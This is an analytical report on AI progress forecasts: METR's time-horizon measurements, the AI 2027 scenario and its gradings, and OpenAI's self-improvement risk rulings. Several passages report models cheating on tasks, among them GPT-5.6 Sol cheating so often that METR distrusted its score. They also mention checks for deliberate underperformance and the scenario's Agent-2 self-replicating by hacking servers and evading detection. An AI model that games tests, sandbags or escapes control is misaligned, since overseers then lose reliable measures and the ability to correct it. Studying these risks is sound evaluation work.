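Three months earlier, in its report on GPT-5, METR had named a 50% horizon of about 40 hours as a level of concern. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), that evaluation included, besides a benchmark score, an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. In the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR did not name a new level and said only that 20 hours was still below the level of concern.

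OpenAI's next models stayed well below METR's worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes. Aigazine reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of roughly 6.5 hours in February 2026, about half that limit. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 exceeded the worst case, though the corrected estimate was below it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview then exceeded it in April. Its horizon may even have been over 20 hours, but METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons that long. METR had made the forecast only for OpenAI, so Anthropic's results do not refute it, but as a limit for the whole industry it would have failed within five months.

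METR had also given examples of tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours and that it expected OpenAI's agents to fail at least half the time. One was writing a text adventure game from a specification. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it failed all five attempts at that task. By mid-2026, agents could finish some projects of that length.

At the current pace, the length of task that public models can complete would rise from 27 hours to 40 in about two months, by late January 2027. METR chose the 40-hour level when it was using easier tasks, so the best models may already have passed it on those tasks.

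### Two personal forecasts

Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, thought progress might be very fast that year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), published in August, said this could have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. METR had just measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for eight hours, but had not called it the most likely outcome.

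Greenblatt then estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Extending the 135-day pace from GPT-5 gives eight hours in early April 2026, but Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February. Greenblatt's very fast scenario was therefore about six months too early, and the date implied by the August estimate was about two months too late.

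On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who soon afterwards joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, so the forecast implied a doubling every five to six months, which is a sensible compromise between the two trends. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later and closed almost half the gap. With ten months of the year left, Cotra wrote that the forecast seemed much too conservative. METR's figure of 27 hours, measured on harder tasks, passed the forecast six weeks before the end of the year.

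METR's own staff did somewhat better in an informal poll about the end of 2026. About a dozen people gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours and 29% that it would pass 32. The horizon has reached 27 hours, so both averages are on the right side of 50% so far. The staff also gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer, because they justifiably doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to keep reporting a comparable number.

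### Too few long tasks

The main technical objection to the recent figures is that there are too few long tasks. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) acknowledged that models were solving many of the original tasks. When few unsolved tasks remain, the estimate depends on a handful of results and on whether those tasks are fair. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

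METR's result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended heavily on how it treated a few tasks and runs. The published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. Removing seven tasks that METR found to be broken or unclear raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also reviewed 385 of the model's runs for cheating, where a model gets a passing score without doing the work, and marked 14 as failures. Counting those 14 as successes, which would be hard to defend, and also removing the seven tasks would have raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the published figure.

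METR also tested the limits of its tasks with an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This agent's horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes without the broken tasks. A few months later, METR was trying to measure models in that range.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they take a lot of work to time. Having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than METR needed to time all the tasks in the original paper. METR therefore uses experts' estimates instead of measured times for some tasks, which adds another source of error.

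Such errors affect the trend less than they affect any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact and calculated from successful attempts only. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by about four months.

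The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because those tasks would then seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Doublings also may not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 tasks take people with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason to distrust trends that include the early range. It does not account for the growth since March 2025, because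 the best models' time horizons were already past 30 minutes by then.

### Neat tasks and real work

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs because they are self-contained, have clear instructions and are scored automatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observed that people nevertheless often post the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace many office workers. The team behind the AI 2027 scenario called the chart the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

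METR measured part of the difference when Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved about as fast on the messier half as on the rest. If that holds for real work, the chart overstates what models can do today but shows roughly the right pace of improvement, and a fixed gap would only make the forecast dates too early.

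METR's human times also come mostly from contractors who have never seen the project before. When contractors fixed problems in METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that METR lists as two hours might therefore take an experienced insider between 7 and 24 minutes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued that the gap is much larger than this and still growing. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how their models handled real internal work. For the same models, he estimated METR-style horizons at 80% success from Epoch's capabilities index. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. By Naam's numbers, the OpenAI horizon was only about 12 minutes.

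Part of the gap may come from how people measured task length. If OpenAI used the times of its own researchers, who know their projects well, the difference between insiders' and contractors' times could account for much of the factor of 33. Some internal requests may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. The long horizons in this comparison are conversions from another index, not METR measurements.

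Naam's claim about growth is harder to answer. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated, and a fixed gap cannot explain that. Four months is too short a period to show that progress on real work is slow, but if the pattern continued for another year, METR's chart would be a poor guide to when AI will automate research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set out to measure how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where they still do poorly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. Models also fell short on real work at Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard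 that Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's capabilities index.

METR's November update also covered work that requires judgment. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are small tests, but designing a good evaluation is much closer to AI research than speeding up a program is. A researcher has to decide what is worth measuring and has no automatic score to check that choice against.

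Models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A design rated just above the bar can apparently still be of no use to METR's staff. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, so forecasters may not get a chart of progress in judgment to use alongside the one for software.

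### What a horizon says about a threshold

A short horizon is good evidence that a model cannot automate research, and METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on this. To make researchers ten times faster, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision. If researchers spend more than a tenth as long checking and correcting the AI's code as they would have spent writing it, the speed-up on that work stays below tenfold, however fast the AI is. A model that fails half of 20-hour tasks needs a lot of checking, so METR could reasonably conclude that a tenfold speed-up was unlikely.

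A long horizon is much weaker evidence that a model can automate research. One problem is reliability. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes at 50% success but only about 30 minutes at 80%. Failures were also concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would not help with the tasks it always failed, so a company that wanted to replace its researchers would still need people for those.

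For this reason, METR relied mainly on other evidence when it examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026: a task about training a small language model faster, together with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher (METR, 2026). METR found a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 on work that can be checked, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

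Time horizons are better evidence about some company thresholds than others. Anthropic's old checkpoint, software tasks of two to eight hours, was the closest match. Opus 4.5's horizon was within that range and Opus 4.6's was above it, and Anthropic deleted the checkpoint the month Opus 4.6 came out. OpenAI's High level depends on how much a model helps researchers, which might be a great deal even if people have to check all its work, so a model with a fairly short horizon could reach it.

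Anthropic's current threshold concerns the pace of progress, so the doubling time is more relevant than the horizon itself. When the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, the horizon grows almost twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, which, taken alone, looks much like the doubled rate of progress in Anthropic's test. But the test's other baseline is Anthropic's fastest progress without much AI help. If that was closer to the four-month trend, the speed-up is only about 11%. The chart also cannot show whether the speed-up came from AI or from larger training runs and better methods, so METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to draw on the company's internal evidence.

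## How does the AI 2027 scenario compare with events, and did slower forecasts do better?

METR's trend was also the starting point for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 and has since graded it twice. The group estimated that events ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025 and at 70% to 90% by August 2026. In November it announced that events were five months ahead of the scenario on one measure. That lead is probably smaller, and events are still well behind the scenario when measured by METR's task lengths. Slower forecasts looked more accurate than the scenario at the end of 2025 and less so a year later, but none of the main dates they predicted has arrived.

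### The scenario's dates and its authors' dates

The central milestone in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as a system that a company can run, using 5% of its computing power, as 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must also finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition allows people to keep deciding which experiments are worth running. In the scenario, OpenBrain has such a system in March 2027.

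The scenario expresses AI's help with research as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress (getting more capability from the same computing power) in one week with AI as it would in three weeks without it. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) specified that "without AI" means using no AI systems newer than 2024 in research, and that the company may not expand its computing power much in either case.

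Growth in computing power counts separately. The AI Futures Project assumed that it supplied about half of normal AI progress and would continue at its normal rate. If *M* is the multiplier, then

overall speed = (*M* + 1) / 2

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Multiplier | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI assistants speed up coding | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| End of 2026 | The last months before a new model, Agent-2 | 1.9 | 1.45 |
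| January 2027 | Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top research engineers | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Most staff can no longer usefully contribute | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 13 |

The research speedups in AI 2027 are small compared with the size of the AI workforce. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, and algorithms improve four times as fast (five times in the supplement). Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned that writing code might become 100 times faster, but experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss the results.

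In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to replicate autonomously by hacking into servers, installing copies of itself and evading detection. The models METR studied in early 2026 could not have withstood a determined shutdown effort by their own developers. In April, FutureSearch judged in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had not reached Agent-2's level.

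The scenario's March 2027 date for a superhuman coder was earlier than its authors' median forecasts, which ranged from 2028 to 2030. Their most likely single years were 2027 and 2028. The medians were later because a project can run many years late but only a couple of years early. The launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, reports that Kokotajlo's median for the start of very rapid progress moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. It suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile outcome for speed.

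This affects scoring, because the authors' actual forecast will be right if events run somewhat slower than the scenario. It also made the title awkward, and a critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* complained that the authors' warning would look false just before people needed it.

In May 2025, after outside criticism, Lifland revised one of the two models behind the scenario's dates, the one that extends METR's time horizons. Its median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly because the revision handled diminishing returns better. In December the forecasters disclosed a bug in the other model, which had exaggerated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived. In their example, the multiplier halfway to that point should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The bug had made that model's median about nine months earlier.

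### How the authors arrived at 65%

The first grading, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened by the end of 2025. The group expressed each comparison as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted.

The results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
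- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a valuation that the scenario had placed in June.
- METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the authors had published, which contained an error.

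The group averaged the results within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The group rejected that approach because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging by category is reasonable if the aim is to track what AI can do, but it heavily affects the headline figure.

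In the scenario, OpenBrain automates coding around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months and happen in late 2027, and superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for this it put the two milestones in mid-2028 and mid-2030.

AI 2027 scored poorly on AI's effect on research, mainly because its authors had misjudged the starting level. Nobody can directly observe the progress multiplier, the scenario's measure of this effect, so they estimated it from evidence on how much faster AI makes programmers and researchers. By early 2026 they thought the multiplier at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of that year, which meant it had hardly moved on the scenario's scale.

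### METR's developer trial

Much of the evidence for a lower starting point came from a trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, which is equivalent to a researcher uplift of about 0.84, where 1 means no effect. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

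The trial is strong evidence about its own setting, because random assignment removes the most obvious source of bias. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, whose staff had newer tools and often write new code instead of maintaining old projects. Its most lasting lesson is probably that surveys are an unreliable way to measure how much AI helps, since people who had just finished the work were wrong even about whether it had helped.

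According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), METR's follow-up in February 2026 found that AI sped developers up by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considered these figures too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might forbid them to use it. The trial and its follow-up suggest that AI went from slowing experienced developers down to speeding them up, but the size of the change is very uncertain.

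In a later reply to a reader, one of the scenario's authors called the low uplift score "arguably" unfair. The reply argued that the starting estimate was too high because METR had not yet published its trial when the group wrote *AI 2027*, and that the score hides real growth during 2025. The AI Futures Project is still very uncertain about the absolute level of uplift. The argument is right about growth, which is what is needed to extend the trend. But the companies' thresholds depend on how much AI helps or how fast it progresses, and a scenario that starts too high will reach a given level too early even if its growth rate is correct.

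For the second grading, in August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated uplift separately for public models and for companies' internal ones, instead of grading one number against both predictions. Uplift still scored much lower than most other measures. The overall pace rose to between 70% and 90%, though part of the rise may be due to the group dropping old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly. The group also marked some of the scenario's political predictions as wrong, because China had not, by mid-2026, merged its AI companies into the single national project the scenario described.

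### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The authors' forecasts moved by years in both directions. The table gives medians, except in the last row. The automated coder milestone, which is somewhat weaker than the superhuman coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
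| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Forecasts moved later in 2025 partly because progress was slower than expected and partly because the forecasting models improved. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier models. A large part of the difference came from the new model's lower estimate of how much AI would help before coding was fully automated.

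The delay lasted only a few months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount. According to FutureSearch's account of the update, the medians moved because METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half, and because coding agents, above all Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed the authors when they used them.

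By August the group had found a measure it preferred to time horizons. It took the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtracted 1 so that no effect counts as zero, and assumed that the remainder grows exponentially. If the speed-up is *U* now and must reach *V* for an automated coder, and the remainder doubles every *d* months, then

months remaining = *d* × log₂((*V* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The doubling time applies to the speed-up minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That is about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the speed-up would reach 20 in May 2028. A fuller model, in which the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the work, gave earlier dates.

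The doubling time is the weakest input because it rests largely on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported coding speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Lifland and colleagues argued that the growth rate is still informative if employees exaggerate by a constant amount, and Kokotajlo used a slower rate than the surveys implied. But the first survey covered 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and reported a median, while the second reported a geometric mean. METR's trial also gives reason to doubt that people can judge their own speed-up well enough for this purpose.

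Three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates for an automated coder. The forecasters took some encouragement from that but acknowledged that they might have chosen their inputs with their existing views in mind. Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and the agreement between the three methods was not a sign of accuracy.

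The November 10 update accepted METR's estimate. Every author now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

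They supported the new dates with several rough extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. The runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate had a median of February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so they don't confirm the dates independently. The authors published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought any such errors were very unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

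The milestone had also become easier to reach. In April 2025 it was a superhuman AI researcher that could match the best human researcher at 30 times the speed and was cheap enough to run 30 times as many copies as there were human researchers. In November 2026 the milestone was roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A forecast of 2027 under the new definition is therefore not quite a return to the scenario's August 2027.

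In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Is reality ahead of the scenario?

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The day before, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had also called METR's result several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is inexact because the scenario's multiplier covers only progress in algorithms, while METR estimated the pace at which overall capabilities improve.

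METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. To raise the overall pace that much through better algorithms alone, AI would need a multiplier of about 2.4 (2 × 1.7 − 1). The scenario passes 2.4 in January 2027. METR's estimate describes October 2026, so by this calculation reality was about three months ahead of the scenario, rather than five.

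The scenario's multiplier is 1.7 in the second half of 2026, so comparing the two measures directly would suggest that actual progress was roughly on schedule. But the measures differ in a way that makes actual progress look slower than it is, and correcting for this supports the claim that it is ahead of the scenario.

However, the lead is far from certain, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and its figure for AI's share was a guess.

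| Assumption | Overall speed-up from AI | Equivalent multiplier | When the scenario reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled pace, 80% due to AI | 1.7 | 2.4 | January 2027 |
| Doubled pace, half due to AI | 1.4 | 1.8 | Late 2026 |
| Pace up 1.3 times, 80% due to AI | 1.2 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| Pace up 3 times, 80% due to AI | 2.4 | 3.8 | About March 2027 |

Within METR's range, reality could be anywhere from about eight months behind the scenario to five months ahead. Outsiders cannot narrow the range much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

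Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that AI's contribution was much smaller, partly because Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of that computing power raises the pace of progress 1.24 times with no extra help from AI. Dividing METR's doubling by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.6 for AI, equivalent to a multiplier of 2.2. The scenario reaches that multiplier in January 2027 too, so this objection alone hardly changes the result.

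Tadepalli's other argument would put reality well behind the scenario. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an earlier model that already helped them. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculated that this implied an overall speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12 times. But the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 gave, and Tadepalli also expected the true effect to be larger.

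METR's task lengths suggest that events are behind the scenario, unlike its estimate of acceleration. The AI 2027 group's original model required a time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80% success by the end of 2026 for events to keep up with the scenario. METR's latest figure for public models is at most 27 hours at 50% success. In METR's 2025 data, horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, so the latest 80% horizon would be between five and six hours. At the current doubling time, reaching 120 hours would take about 16 months, which puts events more than a year behind by this measure.

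METR's newer tasks are harder, and companies have better models internally, but these two factors probably don't explain the whole gap. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI with fairly short time horizons can speed up research more than the scenario assumed. That is plausible, since people can divide research into shorter pieces and check the results. METR may instead have overestimated the acceleration, or AI's part in it.

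### The slower forecasts

Professional forecasters at FutureSearch studied the same models in 2025 and gave a median forecast of 2033 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, with an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050. They expected bottlenecks in research, commercial distractions and government intervention.

FutureSearch's forecasters disagreed with Lifland and Jurkovic mainly about obstacles other than the growth in task lengths. All of them estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would separate an AI that could ace a benchmark of research tasks from a superhuman coder. FutureSearch allowed about 13 months for longer tasks, less than Lifland's 18 or Jurkovic's 16. But it allowed 11 months for very large codebases, where the others each allowed three, and 18 months for working without automatic feedback, where Lifland allowed six and Jurkovic three. It also left far more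 time for unforeseen problems.

*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which set out FutureSearch's reasoning, added that METR's tasks compare AI with competent people, while the milestone requires AI to beat the best engineer at a leading company. Rapid growth in METR's time horizon therefore doesn't necessarily settle the dispute. METR's results on work that isn't scored automatically are more relevant. METR has found models weaker on such work but improving, which suggests that FutureSearch was right about where the difficulty lay, though not necessarily about how many months it would add.

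After a year, FutureSearch moved its forecast for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031. (Its review started from its model's result of 2032, not the 2033 it had given after adjusting for other factors.) It still considered a superhuman coder in March 2027 unlikely, but found uncomfortable parallels with the scenario, such as Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon and its decision to restrict a model with strong hacking skills. Those parallels are mostly about politics and security, so they are weak evidence about automated research, and a one-year shift seems proportionate. FutureSearch published the review in April, well before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

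None of these forecasts for the superhuman coder can be scored yet. Nothing published by early December 2026 shows an AI that meets the definition, which is consistent with every median from 2028 to 2033. If March 2027 passes without one, the scenario's date will be wrong, but the authors' medians and FutureSearch's could still prove correct.

On two shorter-range questions that can now be checked, more conventional forecasters did no better overall than *AI 2027*. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on that benchmark. The respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, while the scenario was nearly right about OpenAI's revenue.

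Other slow forecasts concern much broader milestones. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a panel estimated in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. A superhuman coder could arrive in 2027 without contradicting either date, because an AI might automate programming long before it can replace lawyers, managers and teachers.

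The panel's answers conflict with the AI Futures Project's forecast of a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Such an AI would reach the panel's milestone about two decades before the panel's median dates. If no such AI exists at the end of 2027, that would be evidence against the Project's forecast but little evidence about the panel's.

The researcher Ege Erdil gave a forecast between these extremes after METR's assessment came out. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Nobody can score the 20% forecast before the end of 2028 unless the explosion comes first, and a single outcome would be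 weak evidence of whether 20% was the right number.

METR's assessment is less relevant to these broader forecasts than to the scenario. As Tadepalli argued, people who expect a long wait often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but they doubt that an automated researcher could quickly master everything else, because data from other fields may be hard to collect. METR's evidence comes from inside one AI company, so it cannot establish whether they are right.

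## What did OpenAI and Google DeepMind rule, and had forecasters expected it?

On November 17, 2026, a week after Anthropic's determination, OpenAI ruled that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for AI self-improvement, the lower of its two thresholds. In September it had put the previous Astra model below that level. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, but one of its executives described a larger role for AI a month later. People who forecast OpenAI's rulings for 2025 did about as well as if they had answered 50% every time, and their survey had no question about the level that GPT-6.2 Astra reached.

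### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest's survey about 2025, whose respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores and underestimated revenue, also asked about OpenAI's rulings. It drew 421 responses. According to Epoch AI, most respondents had some background in AI, usually of five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so respondents as a group were more likely than most people to expect OpenAI to raise its risk levels.

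OpenAI's 2023 framework had four risk categories and four levels, from Low to Critical. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise each category by one level during the year.

| Category | Change | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | No result, because OpenAI dropped the category |
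| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, so 0 is a perfect score. The three median forecasts with known outcomes average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score. Most of the error came from the weapons question, where the median respondent gave only a 30% chance to something that happened.

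The forecasters' grade depended partly on OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework. If OpenAI had kept the category and left it at Medium, the average over four questions would have been 0.23, slightly better than answering 50% throughout. If it had raised persuasion to High, the average would have been 0.28, worse than answering 50%. These differences mean little with so few questions.

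Of the four categories, model autonomy is the closest to automated research, since it covered self-improvement as well as avoiding shutdown. The respondents correctly predicted that OpenAI would raise it to Medium. But in April 2025 OpenAI replaced it with a self-improvement category that starts at High, so the Medium forecast is little help in predicting when a model would reach the lowest level that now counts.

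Respondents who explained their answers often thought OpenAI had an incentive not to report dangerous abilities. Some reasoned the same way about Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, where the median forecast for the best score was 62% and the result was 82%. Suspicion of the companies was reasonable, but it made these forecasts worse. Respondents also doubted that models could do much to help non-experts make a biological weapon, and Epoch AI considered this doubt the bigger mistake.

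### From "below High" to High

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model rated High for self-improvement that OpenAI has released outside the company. Every earlier release, back to GPT-5 in August 2025, was therefore below High. The ruling on GPT-5 was probably easy, since METR measured the model's time horizon at a little over two hours. The 2026 rulings were harder, and OpenAI changed its tests in mid-2026.

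OpenAI introduced the new tests in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July. Models were close to the maximum score on one of the old tests, Monorepo-Bench. Another, OPQA, turned out to include problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions, so it may have made earlier models look weaker than they were.

The new set has five tests:

- **Research debugging.** The model looks for 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Six of these tasks involve finding misbehaving models or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for.
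- **KernelGen 1P.** The model writes low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware and makes them run faster.
- **NanoGPT.** The model speeds up the training of a small language model on a single processor.
- **PostTrainBench Lite.** The model has five hours and one processor to improve a downloadable model's score on a set benchmark. There are 12 combinations of model and benchmark.
- **MLE-Bench Revised.** The model enters 72 machine-learning competitions.

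The NanoGPT score is the share of training time that the model saves. If training originally took *t*₀ and now takes *t*, then

score = (*t*₀ − *t*) / *t*₀

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means training takes about 28% as long as before. On PostTrainBench Lite, a score of 0 means no improvement on the raw model, and 1 means matching a reference version further trained to follow instructions. An AI judge checks for cheating, such as training on the answers, and scores those attempts 0.

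OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) below its High threshold. Sol and Terra did better than GPT-5.5 at debugging and small-scale training, but they still solved only some of the bugs. On PostTrainBench Lite, they often relied on a few familiar strategies. When they reasoned for longer, they sometimes tuned the model they were training so closely to the test that its performance suffered, which OpenAI called a poor research decision.

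METR also examined GPT-5.6 Sol before the release. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, but Sol cheated so often that METR did not trust the result. METR relied instead on other test results and incident reports from OpenAI, and judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgment is an outside check on whether the model was near Critical, but not on the ruling on High, which requires much less.

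OpenAI's next ruling looks less secure. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reported a score of 78.05% on research debugging, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. If the bugs are treated as a sample of those that OpenAI's researchers meet, a test this small has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points in either direction.

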